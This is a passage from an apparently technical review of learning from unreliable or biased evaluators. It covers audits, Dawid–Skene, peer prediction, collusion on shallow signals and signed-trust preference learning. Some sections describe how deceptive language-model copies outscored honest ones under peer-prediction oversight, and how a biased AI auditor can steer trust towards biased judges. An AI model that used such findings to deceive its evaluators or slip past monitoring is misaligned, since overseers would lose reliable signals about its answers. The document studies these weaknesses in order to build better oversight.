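The symbol $\tilde O$ leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The first term comes from having to learn whom to trust, and $p$ is the share of rounds with an audit. The VC dimension, $d_{VC}$, measures how complicated the boundary can be between situations where an evaluator is reliable and those where it isn't. If $d$ numbers describe each situation and the boundary is straight, $d_{VC}$ is $d+1$. The first term halves when audits are four times as frequent and doubles when $d_{VC}$ is four times as large.

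The second term is the ordinary loss from learning which actions are good. The third comes from the bias $\epsilon$ that an evaluator can have and still count as reliable. This third term grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so $\epsilon = 0.05$ allows a loss of up to 500 over 10,000 rounds.

The formula predicts smooth improvement as audits increase, with no sharp bend at 5%. With 20 numbers and a straight boundary, the first two terms add up to about $66\sqrt{T}$ at an audit rate of 1%, $40\sqrt{T}$ at 5% and $30\sqrt{T}$ at 20%. The paper calls the bend consistent with the theory, although the theory doesn't predict its location.

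The paper also shows why trusting a biased evaluator can do more harm than ignoring an honest one. If the learner wrongly trusts a biased evaluator, its reward estimates settle on the wrong values, and more feedback doesn't correct them. If it wrongly distrusts an honest one, its estimates are still right on average but rest on less data. When the learner keeps a share $\rho$ of the sound feedback, the second term becomes $d\sqrt{T/\rho}$, so discarding three-quarters of that feedback only doubles the term. A wrong choice that loses 0.6 in reward every round loses 6,000 over 10,000 rounds. Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that the learner should be cautious about whom it trusts.

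There are exceptions in both directions. Trusting a yes-man slows learning but doesn't cause a permanent error. Distrusting an honest evaluator is very harmful if nobody else is honest in that situation, because $\rho$ is then close to zero. The learner needs at least one honest evaluator in every situation, since it can't learn much from evaluators it correctly ignores, but the theorem's stated assumptions don't require this.

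The guarantee assumes that, in every situation, the audits label each evaluator correctly more than half the time, and yes-men can violate this assumption. A yes-man is unreliable in any situation where some action is bad, but its score of 1.0 matches the audit whenever the learner picks a good action. Once the learner picks good actions more than half the time, the audits mostly label the yes-man reliable, and the guarantee no longer applies. An honest evaluator's score of 0.8 for a good action is also further from the audit's verdict of 1 than the yes-man's score is.

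The paper says the algorithm suppressed the yes-men because their scores were "uncorrelated with audits", but the algorithm's rule checks how close the scores are to the audits, not how well the two correlate. The yes-men may have lost the algorithm's trust early, when most of the learner's choices were bad. The paper doesn't report whether they would have regained it in a longer run.

### Whether audits alone would be enough

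To show that an algorithm learns something useful from biased evaluators, a researcher has to compare it with a learner that ignores the evaluators and uses only the audits. Ghasemi and Crowley include such a learner in the design of the March experiment and call this comparison one of the two most revealing, but they don't say how well the learner did when they discuss the results.

Earlier work suggests that it could have done well. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner whose observed rewards an attacker can change at will. The learner can check the true rewards, but tries to do so rarely. One method checks the reward of every choice until it has identified the best action with confidence, then always takes that action and ignores further feedback. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$,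 as it would without an attacker.

The number of checks also grows with $\log T$ divided by the square of the gap between the actions. In the running example, where the gap is 0.6, that ratio is about 26 for 10,000 rounds and 38 for a million. The actual number of checks is some constant times this ratio, so it grows very slowly. Rangi and colleagues prove that no method can achieve the same regret against every attacker if its number of checks grows more slowly than this. ESA's bandit test provided about 500 audits for ten actions, so the audits alone might have identified the best action.

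A similar question arises about the guarantee for CESA-LinUCB. Suppose a learner applies a standard linear method only to the rounds with an audit, and its regret over $n$ such rounds is about $d\sqrt{n}$. Chance decides which rounds get an audit, so the learner does equally well in the others, and its total regret is $1/p$ times as large:

$$\frac{1}{p}\, d\sqrt{pT} = d\sqrt{\frac{T}{p}}.$$

With 20 numbers and audits in 5% of rounds, this is about $89\sqrt{T}$, compared with $40\sqrt{T}$ plus the tolerance term for CESA-LinUCB. Both formulas omit constants that could remove the difference, so the guarantee doesn't establish that the biased evaluators' feedback helped.

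Evaluators' feedback should help most when it is easier to learn who is reliable than which answer is right. For example, an evaluator's honesty may depend only on whether a question is political, while the right answer depends on every detail of the question. A few hundred audits could then be enough to learn whom to trust on each topic, but far too few to learn the answers.

### Real judges and biased audits

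Both papers by Ghasemi and Crowley use only simulated evaluators. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried a related method on ten real AI judges. For each judge, they trained a model to predict from features of a text, such as its length and topic, whether the judge's score would be close to a human expert's. For each new text, they chose the judges predicted to be most reliable and averaged their scores, weighted by predicted reliability.

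One task was to rate whether an answer is supported by the documents it draws on. Li and colleagues measured agreement with people using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Method | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| Fixed weights learned from human ratings | 0.65 |
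| Weights that depend on the text | 0.68 |

Fixed weights added 0.07 over the plain average, and letting the weights vary with the text added another 0.03. Varying the weights helped more in some other tests. On one dataset for judging completeness, varying weights reached 0.54, compared with 0.42 for the best single judge and 0.38 for the best fixed combination.

The judges' reliability depended on the text. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as other judges on short answers, but it often gave full marks to long answers that the documents didn't support. The method learned to choose it less often for long answers. However, Li and colleagues used human ratings for 60% of their data to train the method and for another 20% to tune it, far more than occasional audits would provide. What the method learned also carried over only partly to new subject areas.

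If another AI model does the audits, it may share the evaluator's bias. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), which examines claims that AI systems can improve themselves, uses a number $\lambda$ for how much of the bias is shared, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The audit misstates the system's true improvement by $\lambda$ times the change in the evaluator's bias.

Applying this to ESA shows that audits can identify the honest evaluators only if the auditor has less than half the bias of the biased evaluators. Suppose biased evaluators add 0.8 to answers that agree with the user, and the auditor adds $0.8\lambda$. On those answers, honest evaluators differ from the audit by $0.8\lambda$ and biased ones by $0.8(1-\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ both differ by 0.4, so the audits can't separate them. Above 0.5, each audit of an agreeing answer moves weight towards the biased evaluators.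 Using a model from a different company as the auditor doesn't guarantee a low $\lambda$, because models from different families can share a bias.

### Judging feedback from the learner's own behaviour

In *Learning to Trust Experience* (January 2026), Zhang, Yao and colleagues try to do without audits. They assume that misleading feedback leaves traces in how a learner changes, so their system tracks how far the policy moves between updates, whether it keeps favoring the same action, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. At regular intervals, the system sorts recent experiences into stable and unstable groups and gives those that look unstable less weight in training. It rates individual experiences rather than evaluators, and it can restore trust later.

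Zhang and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. When they replaced 30% of the rewards with random values, the method raised the average return from 805 to 854 and the worst result from 383 to 634. The difference in averages is smaller than the spread between the five runs. When they randomized rewards only in certain states, the improvement was much larger, from 1,054 to 1,914.

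A third test reversed the sign of every reward for the first 30% of training. The system's trust in its experience fell, then recovered once the rewards were correct. The paper reports no returns for this test, so it doesn't show that the lower trust improved behaviour.

Random rewards make a learner's behaviour unstable because they pull it in conflicting directions, but consistently biased rewards may not. An evaluator who always rewards agreement pushes the learner steadily towards agreeing, which could look as stable as learning from honest feedback. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their method works against adversaries who adapt to it, and they acknowledge that a learner's internal behaviour may sometimes contain no usable information about whether its feedback is true.

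## What can be detected without known answers

A tester can detect a pure yes-man without knowing which pieces of work are good. The tester only needs to know that the pieces vary in quality, because the yes-man gives them all the same verdict.

Contradictory answers guarantee this variation. Suppose a tester collects 50 pairs of contradictory answers, such as "antibiotics cure colds" and "antibiotics don't cure colds". Exactly one answer in each pair is right, so half of the answers are good even if nobody knows which half. By the bound given earlier, an evaluator who approves a share $A$ of the answers has a Youden's index, J, of at most $2(1-A)$. An evaluator who approves 98 of the 100 answers has a J of at most 0.04.

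An evaluator who approves one answer from each pair could have a J anywhere from −1 to 1, so varied verdicts don't prove that an evaluator is informative. Some bad evaluators are still easy to catch. Those who decide at random will often contradict themselves when they see the same answers again. Those who reward agreement will change their verdict on a factual answer when the tester reverses the user's stated opinion, which has no bearing on the fact. But if an evaluator is consistent and ignores the user's opinion, these checks can't show whether they prefer the right answers.

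### Estimating reliability from agreement

With several evaluators, a tester can also compare their verdicts with each other. The best-known way to do this is the Dawid–Skene method of 1979, which Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, use as a baseline. It treats both the quality of each item and the approval rates of each evaluator as unknown, and estimates them in turn:

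1. Guess the probability that each item is good, for example by taking the share of evaluators who approved it.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate the share of good items and each evaluator's true and false positive rates. An item with a probability of 0.7 counts as 70% of a good item and 30% of a bad one.
3. Use the estimated rates to recalculate the probability that each item is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

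Step 3 starts from the prior odds that an item is good and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each verdict. The ratio is $\mathrm{TPR}/\mathrm{FPR}$ for an approval and $(1-\mathrm{TPR})/(1-\mathrm{FPR})$ for a rejection. If a careful evaluator approves 90% of good items and 10% of bad ones, each approval multiplies the odds by 9 and each rejection divides them by 9. If a yes-man approves 98% of both, the ratio is 1 for either verdict, so the yes-man's verdicts don't change the odds.

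Yes-men's votes stop affecting the Dawid–Skene estimates even when yes-men are the majority. Suppose half of the items are good, three evaluators never make a mistake, and seven approve everything. A majority vote approves every item. Dawid–Skene starts by giving each bad item a probability of 0.70 of being good, because seven of the ten evaluators approved it. The first round lowers this to 0.28, the second to 0.02 and the third to less than 0.00001, while the good items stay at 1.

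The starting guess matters, though. If step 1 uses a hard majority vote, which sets each probability to either 1 or 0, this panel's votes give every item a probability of 1 of being good. Step 2 then has no bad items to estimate from and sets the share of good items to 100%, and no later round can change that.

The covariance between two evaluators' verdicts explains why yes-men do so little harm here. If the evaluators' errors are independent among items of equal quality, and $g$ is the share of good items, then

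$$\mathrm{Cov}(V_i, V_j) = g(1-g)\,J_i\,J_j.$$

A yes-man's J is zero, so its verdicts have zero covariance with any other evaluator's. Informative evaluators' verdicts do covary, and three such evaluators are enough to work out how informative each one is. Two aren't enough, even if any number of yes-men are added. For example, the product of evaluator 1's covariances with evaluators 2 and 3, divided by the covariance between 2 and 3, is $g(1-g)J_1^2$.

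Reversing the sign of every J in the formula leaves all the covariances unchanged, so agreement alone can't distinguish three good evaluators from three inverted ones judging items whose qualities are swapped. Dawid–Skene needs an outside assumption to choose between these readings, usually that most of the informative evaluators are better than chance.

Simplified versions of the method can lose their protection against yes-men. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) describes a "single-coin" version in which each worker has one accuracy, $p$, for good and bad items alike. With two categories, a worker's vote has a weight of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.2 at 90% accuracy and 0 at 50%. But this version estimates accuracy from how often workers agree, so it would rate two yes-men, who always agree, as perfectly accurate.

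Even the full version fails when evaluators make the same mistakes. Suppose three evaluators judge independently and are each right 90% of the time, while two others copy a chatbot that is right 60% of the time. The copiers match each other on every item, which independent evaluators with that accuracy would almost never do. The model therefore fits the data best when it treats the chatbot's verdicts as the truth. It then estimates the copiers' accuracy at 100% and the independent evaluators' at 58%. The procedure may avoid this wrong solution if it starts close to the truth, but that becomes less likely with more copiers.

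Some methods tolerate limited coordination among workers. Ma and Olshevsky's method discards the highest and lowest estimates of each worker's skill at every step, so that a few corrupt workers can't distort the estimates for the rest. They also describe an earlier algorithm that works even when nearly half of the workers are adversaries, as long as workers label most of the same tasks.

### Why feedback alone can't settle a dispute

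The theorem mentioned earlier from Ghasemi and Crowley's March paper assumes that fewer than half of the evaluators are honest. It compares two possible worlds with identical feedback but different best actions. If the best action leads by $\Delta$ and the worlds differ in a share $\mu$ of rounds, a learner without audits loses at least $\tfrac14 \Delta\mu T$ of latent reward over $T$ rounds in one of the two worlds.

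The conclusion is sound, but the two worlds in the printed proof don't produce identical feedback. In both, the dishonest majority favours action 2, while the honest minority favours whichever action is better. The evaluators therefore disagree in the world where action 1 is better and agree in the other, so a learner can tell the worlds apart by checking for disagreement. Making the dishonest evaluators also switch sides between worlds wouldn't repair the proof, because the majority would then favour a different action in each world.

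Two camps of equal size do repair it. In this example, 60% of the evaluators are yes-men, and the other 40% split into two camps that contradict each other. The better action has a latent reward of 0.9 and the worse one 0.1.

| Evaluators | Score for action 1 | Score for action 2 | If action 1 is better | If action 2 is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A (20%) | 0.9 | 0.1 | Honest | Inverted |
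| Camp B (20%) | 0.1 | 0.9 | Inverted | Honest |
| Yes-men (60%) | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes-men | Yes-men |

Every evaluator gives the same scores in both worlds, and adding random errors doesn't change this if the errors have the same distribution in both. Any rule that uses only the feedback must therefore behave the same way in both worlds. Suppose it chooses action 1 with probability $q$. It loses $0.8(1-q)$ per round on average if action 1 is better and $0.8q$ if action 2 is better. These losses add up to 0.8, so at least one is 0.4 or more, which comes to at least 400 over 1,000 rounds. In general, the loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least $\tfrac12\Delta\mu T$, twice the bound in the theorem.

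In this example, a learner can immediately identify and discard the yes-men because their scores never vary, but it still has to choose between two equally large camps. If one camp were larger, the learner could follow it, but only by assuming that the larger camp is honest. An audit of either action would show which camp is honest, and the audit algorithms described earlier rely on this kind of information.

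### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Peer prediction addresses a related problem, which is how to pay evaluators for careful work that nobody can check. Paying them whenever they agree would reward a group of yes-men in full. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, therefore subtract the agreement that two evaluators would reach anyway. In the simplest version, an evaluator's payment for an item is

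$$\text{agreement on the same item} \;-\; \text{agreement on two different items},$$

where each term is 1 if the evaluator's verdict matches a second evaluator's and 0 if it doesn't. If both evaluators approve everything, they agree on the same item and on different items alike, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0. Someone who approves at random also earns 0 on average.

The expected payment is twice the covariance between the two evaluators' verdicts. If their errors are independent, it equals $2g(1-g)J_iJ_j$. Two evaluators who are each right 90% of the time have a J of 0.8. When half of the items are good, their verdicts match 82% of the time on the same item and 50% of the time on different items, so they earn 0.32 per item on average. A careful evaluator paired with a yes-man also earns nothing, so a tester who uses these payments to measure reliability should average them over several partners.

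Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy. They also show that no other equilibrium pays more if evaluators treat all their items alike. But one other equilibrium pays the same. In it, everyone judges carefully and then reports the opposite, so every J changes sign but the payments don't change. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this strategy unnatural and risky for evaluators, since it can pay less when some of the others always tell the truth.

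Trusted evaluators can also keep a group from becoming lazy. If each evaluator has even a small chance of being matched with a trusted one, careful work earns more than approving everything, even when all the others are lazy. The payments then only have to be large enough to cover the effort. The system doesn't need to know which evaluators are trusted.

### What collusion does to peer prediction

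Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that evaluators can't collude because they don't know who their partners are. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that evaluators can coordinate without knowing each other if they all notice the same superficial feature. Students who grade each other's essays, for instance, can see an essay's length or formatting at a glance.

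Suppose half of the essays are long, length is unrelated to quality, and every student approves only the long ones. Any two students always agree on the same essay, and their verdicts on two different essays match half the time, so each student earns 0.5 per essay. This is more than the 0.32 that careful graders earn, and the students don't have to read the essays. Unlike the verdicts of yes-men, theirs vary, but the payment rule doesn't detect that they vary with length instead of quality.

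Gao and colleagues prove that every scheme has this weakness if it pays evaluators using only their reports and is designed without knowing in advance how the useful information is distributed. For any such scheme, there are situations where all the evaluators would be better off if they coordinated on a signal that takes little effort to get instead of doing the work of evaluating.

Their alternative is to check a random share of the reports against a trusted evaluator and pay a fixed amount for the rest. They had already used such a system in a large class over three years. They prove that, for every peer-prediction scheme of this general kind they knew of, their alternative needs no more checks than combining the scheme with checks.

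The essay example shows why. Suppose trusted graders are always right, the payment for a checked essay uses the same formula, and reading an essay carefully costs a student 0.04. For each checked essay, a careful student earns 0.4 on average, and one who goes by length earns 0. If the pay for unchecked essays is fixed, careful reading is worthwhile once teachers check more than 10% of essays. If peer prediction sets that pay instead, a student who abandons a shared habit of approving long essays loses 0.5 on each unchecked essay, so teachers must check more than 60% of essays to break the habit. They must check about 38% even to make honest grading more profitable for the group as a whole.

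A developer who suspects a particular shared signal can correct for it. Zhang and colleagues consider workers who copy an AI model's labels. The developer also gets labels from an AI model and groups the items by label. Within each group, the developer compares how often workers agree on the same item with how often they agree on different items. A worker who always copies the model gives the same verdict on every item in a group, and so earns nothing, just as a yes-man would.

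Zhang and colleagues tested this on human labels for 3,459 social media comments and 10,461 comparisons of AI answers. They replaced some workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or gave the most common label 90% of the time. The table shows how often a method scored a randomly chosen real worker above a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

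| Labelling task | Dawid–Skene | Ordinary peer prediction | Peer prediction adjusted for AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences between AI answers | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The adjustment helped most with preference data, which developers use to train reward models. Dawid–Skene and ordinary peer prediction got worse as copying became more common, and with some mixtures of cheaters they rated cheaters above real workers. Dawid–Skene often did better than the adjusted method when none of the cheaters copied an AI. The adjusted method worked reliably only when the developer used the same AI model as the cheaters.

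### Peer prediction with language models

Peer prediction can also score written answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use a language model to estimate how probable one model's answer is, before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in log-probability. An answer that carries no information about the question leaves the estimate roughly unchanged and scores about zero. This method scores models that answer questions rather than evaluators, but it also rewards informative agreement.

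Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers and then tried to restore its accuracy. They used peer prediction to choose the better answer in each of 120,000 pairs and trained the model to prefer those answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model used in peer prediction had only 135 million parameters. Choosing the answers with a 7-billion-parameter AI judge instead recovered less.

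Results in other tests varied. Across 36 combinations of expert and answering model, the honest answer scored higher than the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy across topics was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

Peer prediction also became less reliable as the number of deceptive models increased. Qiu and colleagues scored four copies of the same model, with one, two or three of them told to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

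The smaller expert's success is consistent with the impossibility argument, because the method uses the expert model's own knowledge of the questions, which is partial, as well as the feedback. The copies also answered separately, so their false answers didn't have to match. A group that agreed on the same falsehoods would be harder to detect.

### Trust that can be negative

TriTrust-PBRL, the method by Hosseini and colleagues, learns each evaluator's signed trust value, described earlier, together with the reward, so that it can reverse the choices of inverted evaluators. Let $\Delta R$ be the learned reward of the first option minus that of the second, and let $y$ be 1 if evaluator $k$ preferred the first option and 0 otherwise. Each update changes the trust value $\alpha_k$ in proportion to

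$$\sum \big[\,y - \sigma(\alpha_k\,\Delta R)\,\big]\,\Delta R,$$

summed over that evaluator's comparisons. Choices that match the learned reward push trust up, and choices that oppose it push trust down. Random choices have no average effect when trust is zero, and otherwise tend to pull it back towards zero.

Trust depends on agreement with the learned reward, so honest evaluators look inverted if that reward points the wrong way. Hosseini and colleagues try to prevent this by starting with a reward of zero for every option and equal trust in every evaluator. The first update then counts all comparisons equally, so the larger group of informative evaluators determines the reward's direction. They compared this with starting from a large random reward in simulations with known rewards, using 200 runs for each mix of evaluators.

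| Evaluators | Learned the right direction, zero start | Learned the right direction, random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 uninformative | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 inverted | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 inverted | 0% | 62.5% |

The last row shows that the zero start follows the majority even when the majority is wrong. It isn't a reason to prefer a random start, since nobody would know which runs had succeeded.

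Hosseini and colleagues also tried every possible mix of ten evaluators. With a zero start, the method found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable evaluators outnumbered inverted ones. It did little better than chance when the two groups were equal, and it usually failed when there were more inverted evaluators. Uninformative evaluators made little difference, though having many of them made the result less certain when the other two groups were close in size. The method therefore needs more reliable evaluators than inverted ones, but the reliable ones don't have to be a majority of all ten.

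When this condition held, the method did well on simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a target, and one evaluator in four was inverted. The arm succeeded about 85% of the time with TriTrust-PBRL, compared with 100% when it trained on the true reward. With PEBBLE, an earlier method that trusts all evaluators equally, the success rate stayed near zero. The best of the three alternatives reached roughly half TriTrust-PBRL's success rate.

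An inverted evaluator can be more useful than an uninformative one. In a walking task with two reliable and three uninformative evaluators, the robot earned 263 points after 500 comparisons. Replacing one of the uninformative evaluators with an inverted one raised this to 533. Across four such replacements, the average gain was 98 points, and one produced no gain. The advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. Each result comes from only five runs, but a gain makes sense because an inverted evaluator's choices, unlike an uninformative one's, become useful when reversed.

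In the simulations, evaluators who randomly inverted some of their answers ended up with trust near zero or slightly above it. A contextual liar who is honest half the time would probably end up with similar trust.

Negative trust can also do harm. If most evaluators reward agreement, and most comparisons involve users who are wrong, the method will learn to reverse the honest evaluators' choices. Hosseini and colleagues warn of a similar danger when people have different values. The method assumes everyone judges by the same goal, so it could treat a minority with legitimate preferences as inverted and train the system to do the opposite of what they want.

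### How many trusted ratings are enough

A small number of trusted ratings can replace the assumption that most raters are reliable. In the method by Steinhardt and colleagues described earlier, a manager rates some items to identify the honest group. The manager's ratings are necessary whenever the share of reliable raters, $\alpha$, is below one half, because dishonest raters could copy the reliable raters' pattern of ratings exactly but shuffle which items receive them, praising the wrong items just as consistently. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, the rest could form four false groups, each as large and as consistent as the honest one.

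Suppose the manager wants the best share $\beta$ of the items, and will accept an average quality that falls short of the ideal by $\epsilon$. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors and with 99% probability, it is enough to have

$$\frac{\log\big(1/(\alpha\beta\epsilon)\big)}{\beta\epsilon^2} \text{ ratings from the manager} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4} \text{ ratings from each rater.}$$

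If there are more items than raters, each rater's share of the work grows in proportion. The next table sets the unknown constants to 1, so its figures show how the requirements change but aren't practical estimates.

| Reliable raters | Items wanted | Allowed shortfall | Manager's ratings | Ratings per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Best 10% | 0.1 | 6,200 | 12.5 million |
| 2% | Best 10% | 0.1 | 8,500 | 12.5 billion |
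| 20% | Best 50% | 0.2 | 200 | 156,000 |

Cutting the share of reliable raters from 20% to 2% raises the manager's work by only 37%, because the manager just has to identify the honest group. The raters' work grows a thousandfold, because the method has to find a much smaller group among ratings that may overlap very little. Steinhardt and colleagues show that the manager's work is close to the minimum possible when reliable raters are scarce.

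A rater can make many random mistakes and still count as reliable. A rater who agrees with the manager's verdict 60% of the time qualifies, although the guaranteed shortfall is then three times as large as for a perfectly accurate rater.

When the camps are already visible, a manager needs far fewer ratings if they check only items the camps disagree about. In the example with two camps of 20%, suppose the honest camp is right about 90% of the disputed items and the other camp is wrong about the same 90%. A manager who checks three disputed items and picks the camp that was right more often will identify the honest camp 97% of the time. If the camps disagreed about only a tenth of all items, a manager who chose items at random would need about 30 checks to find three disputed ones.
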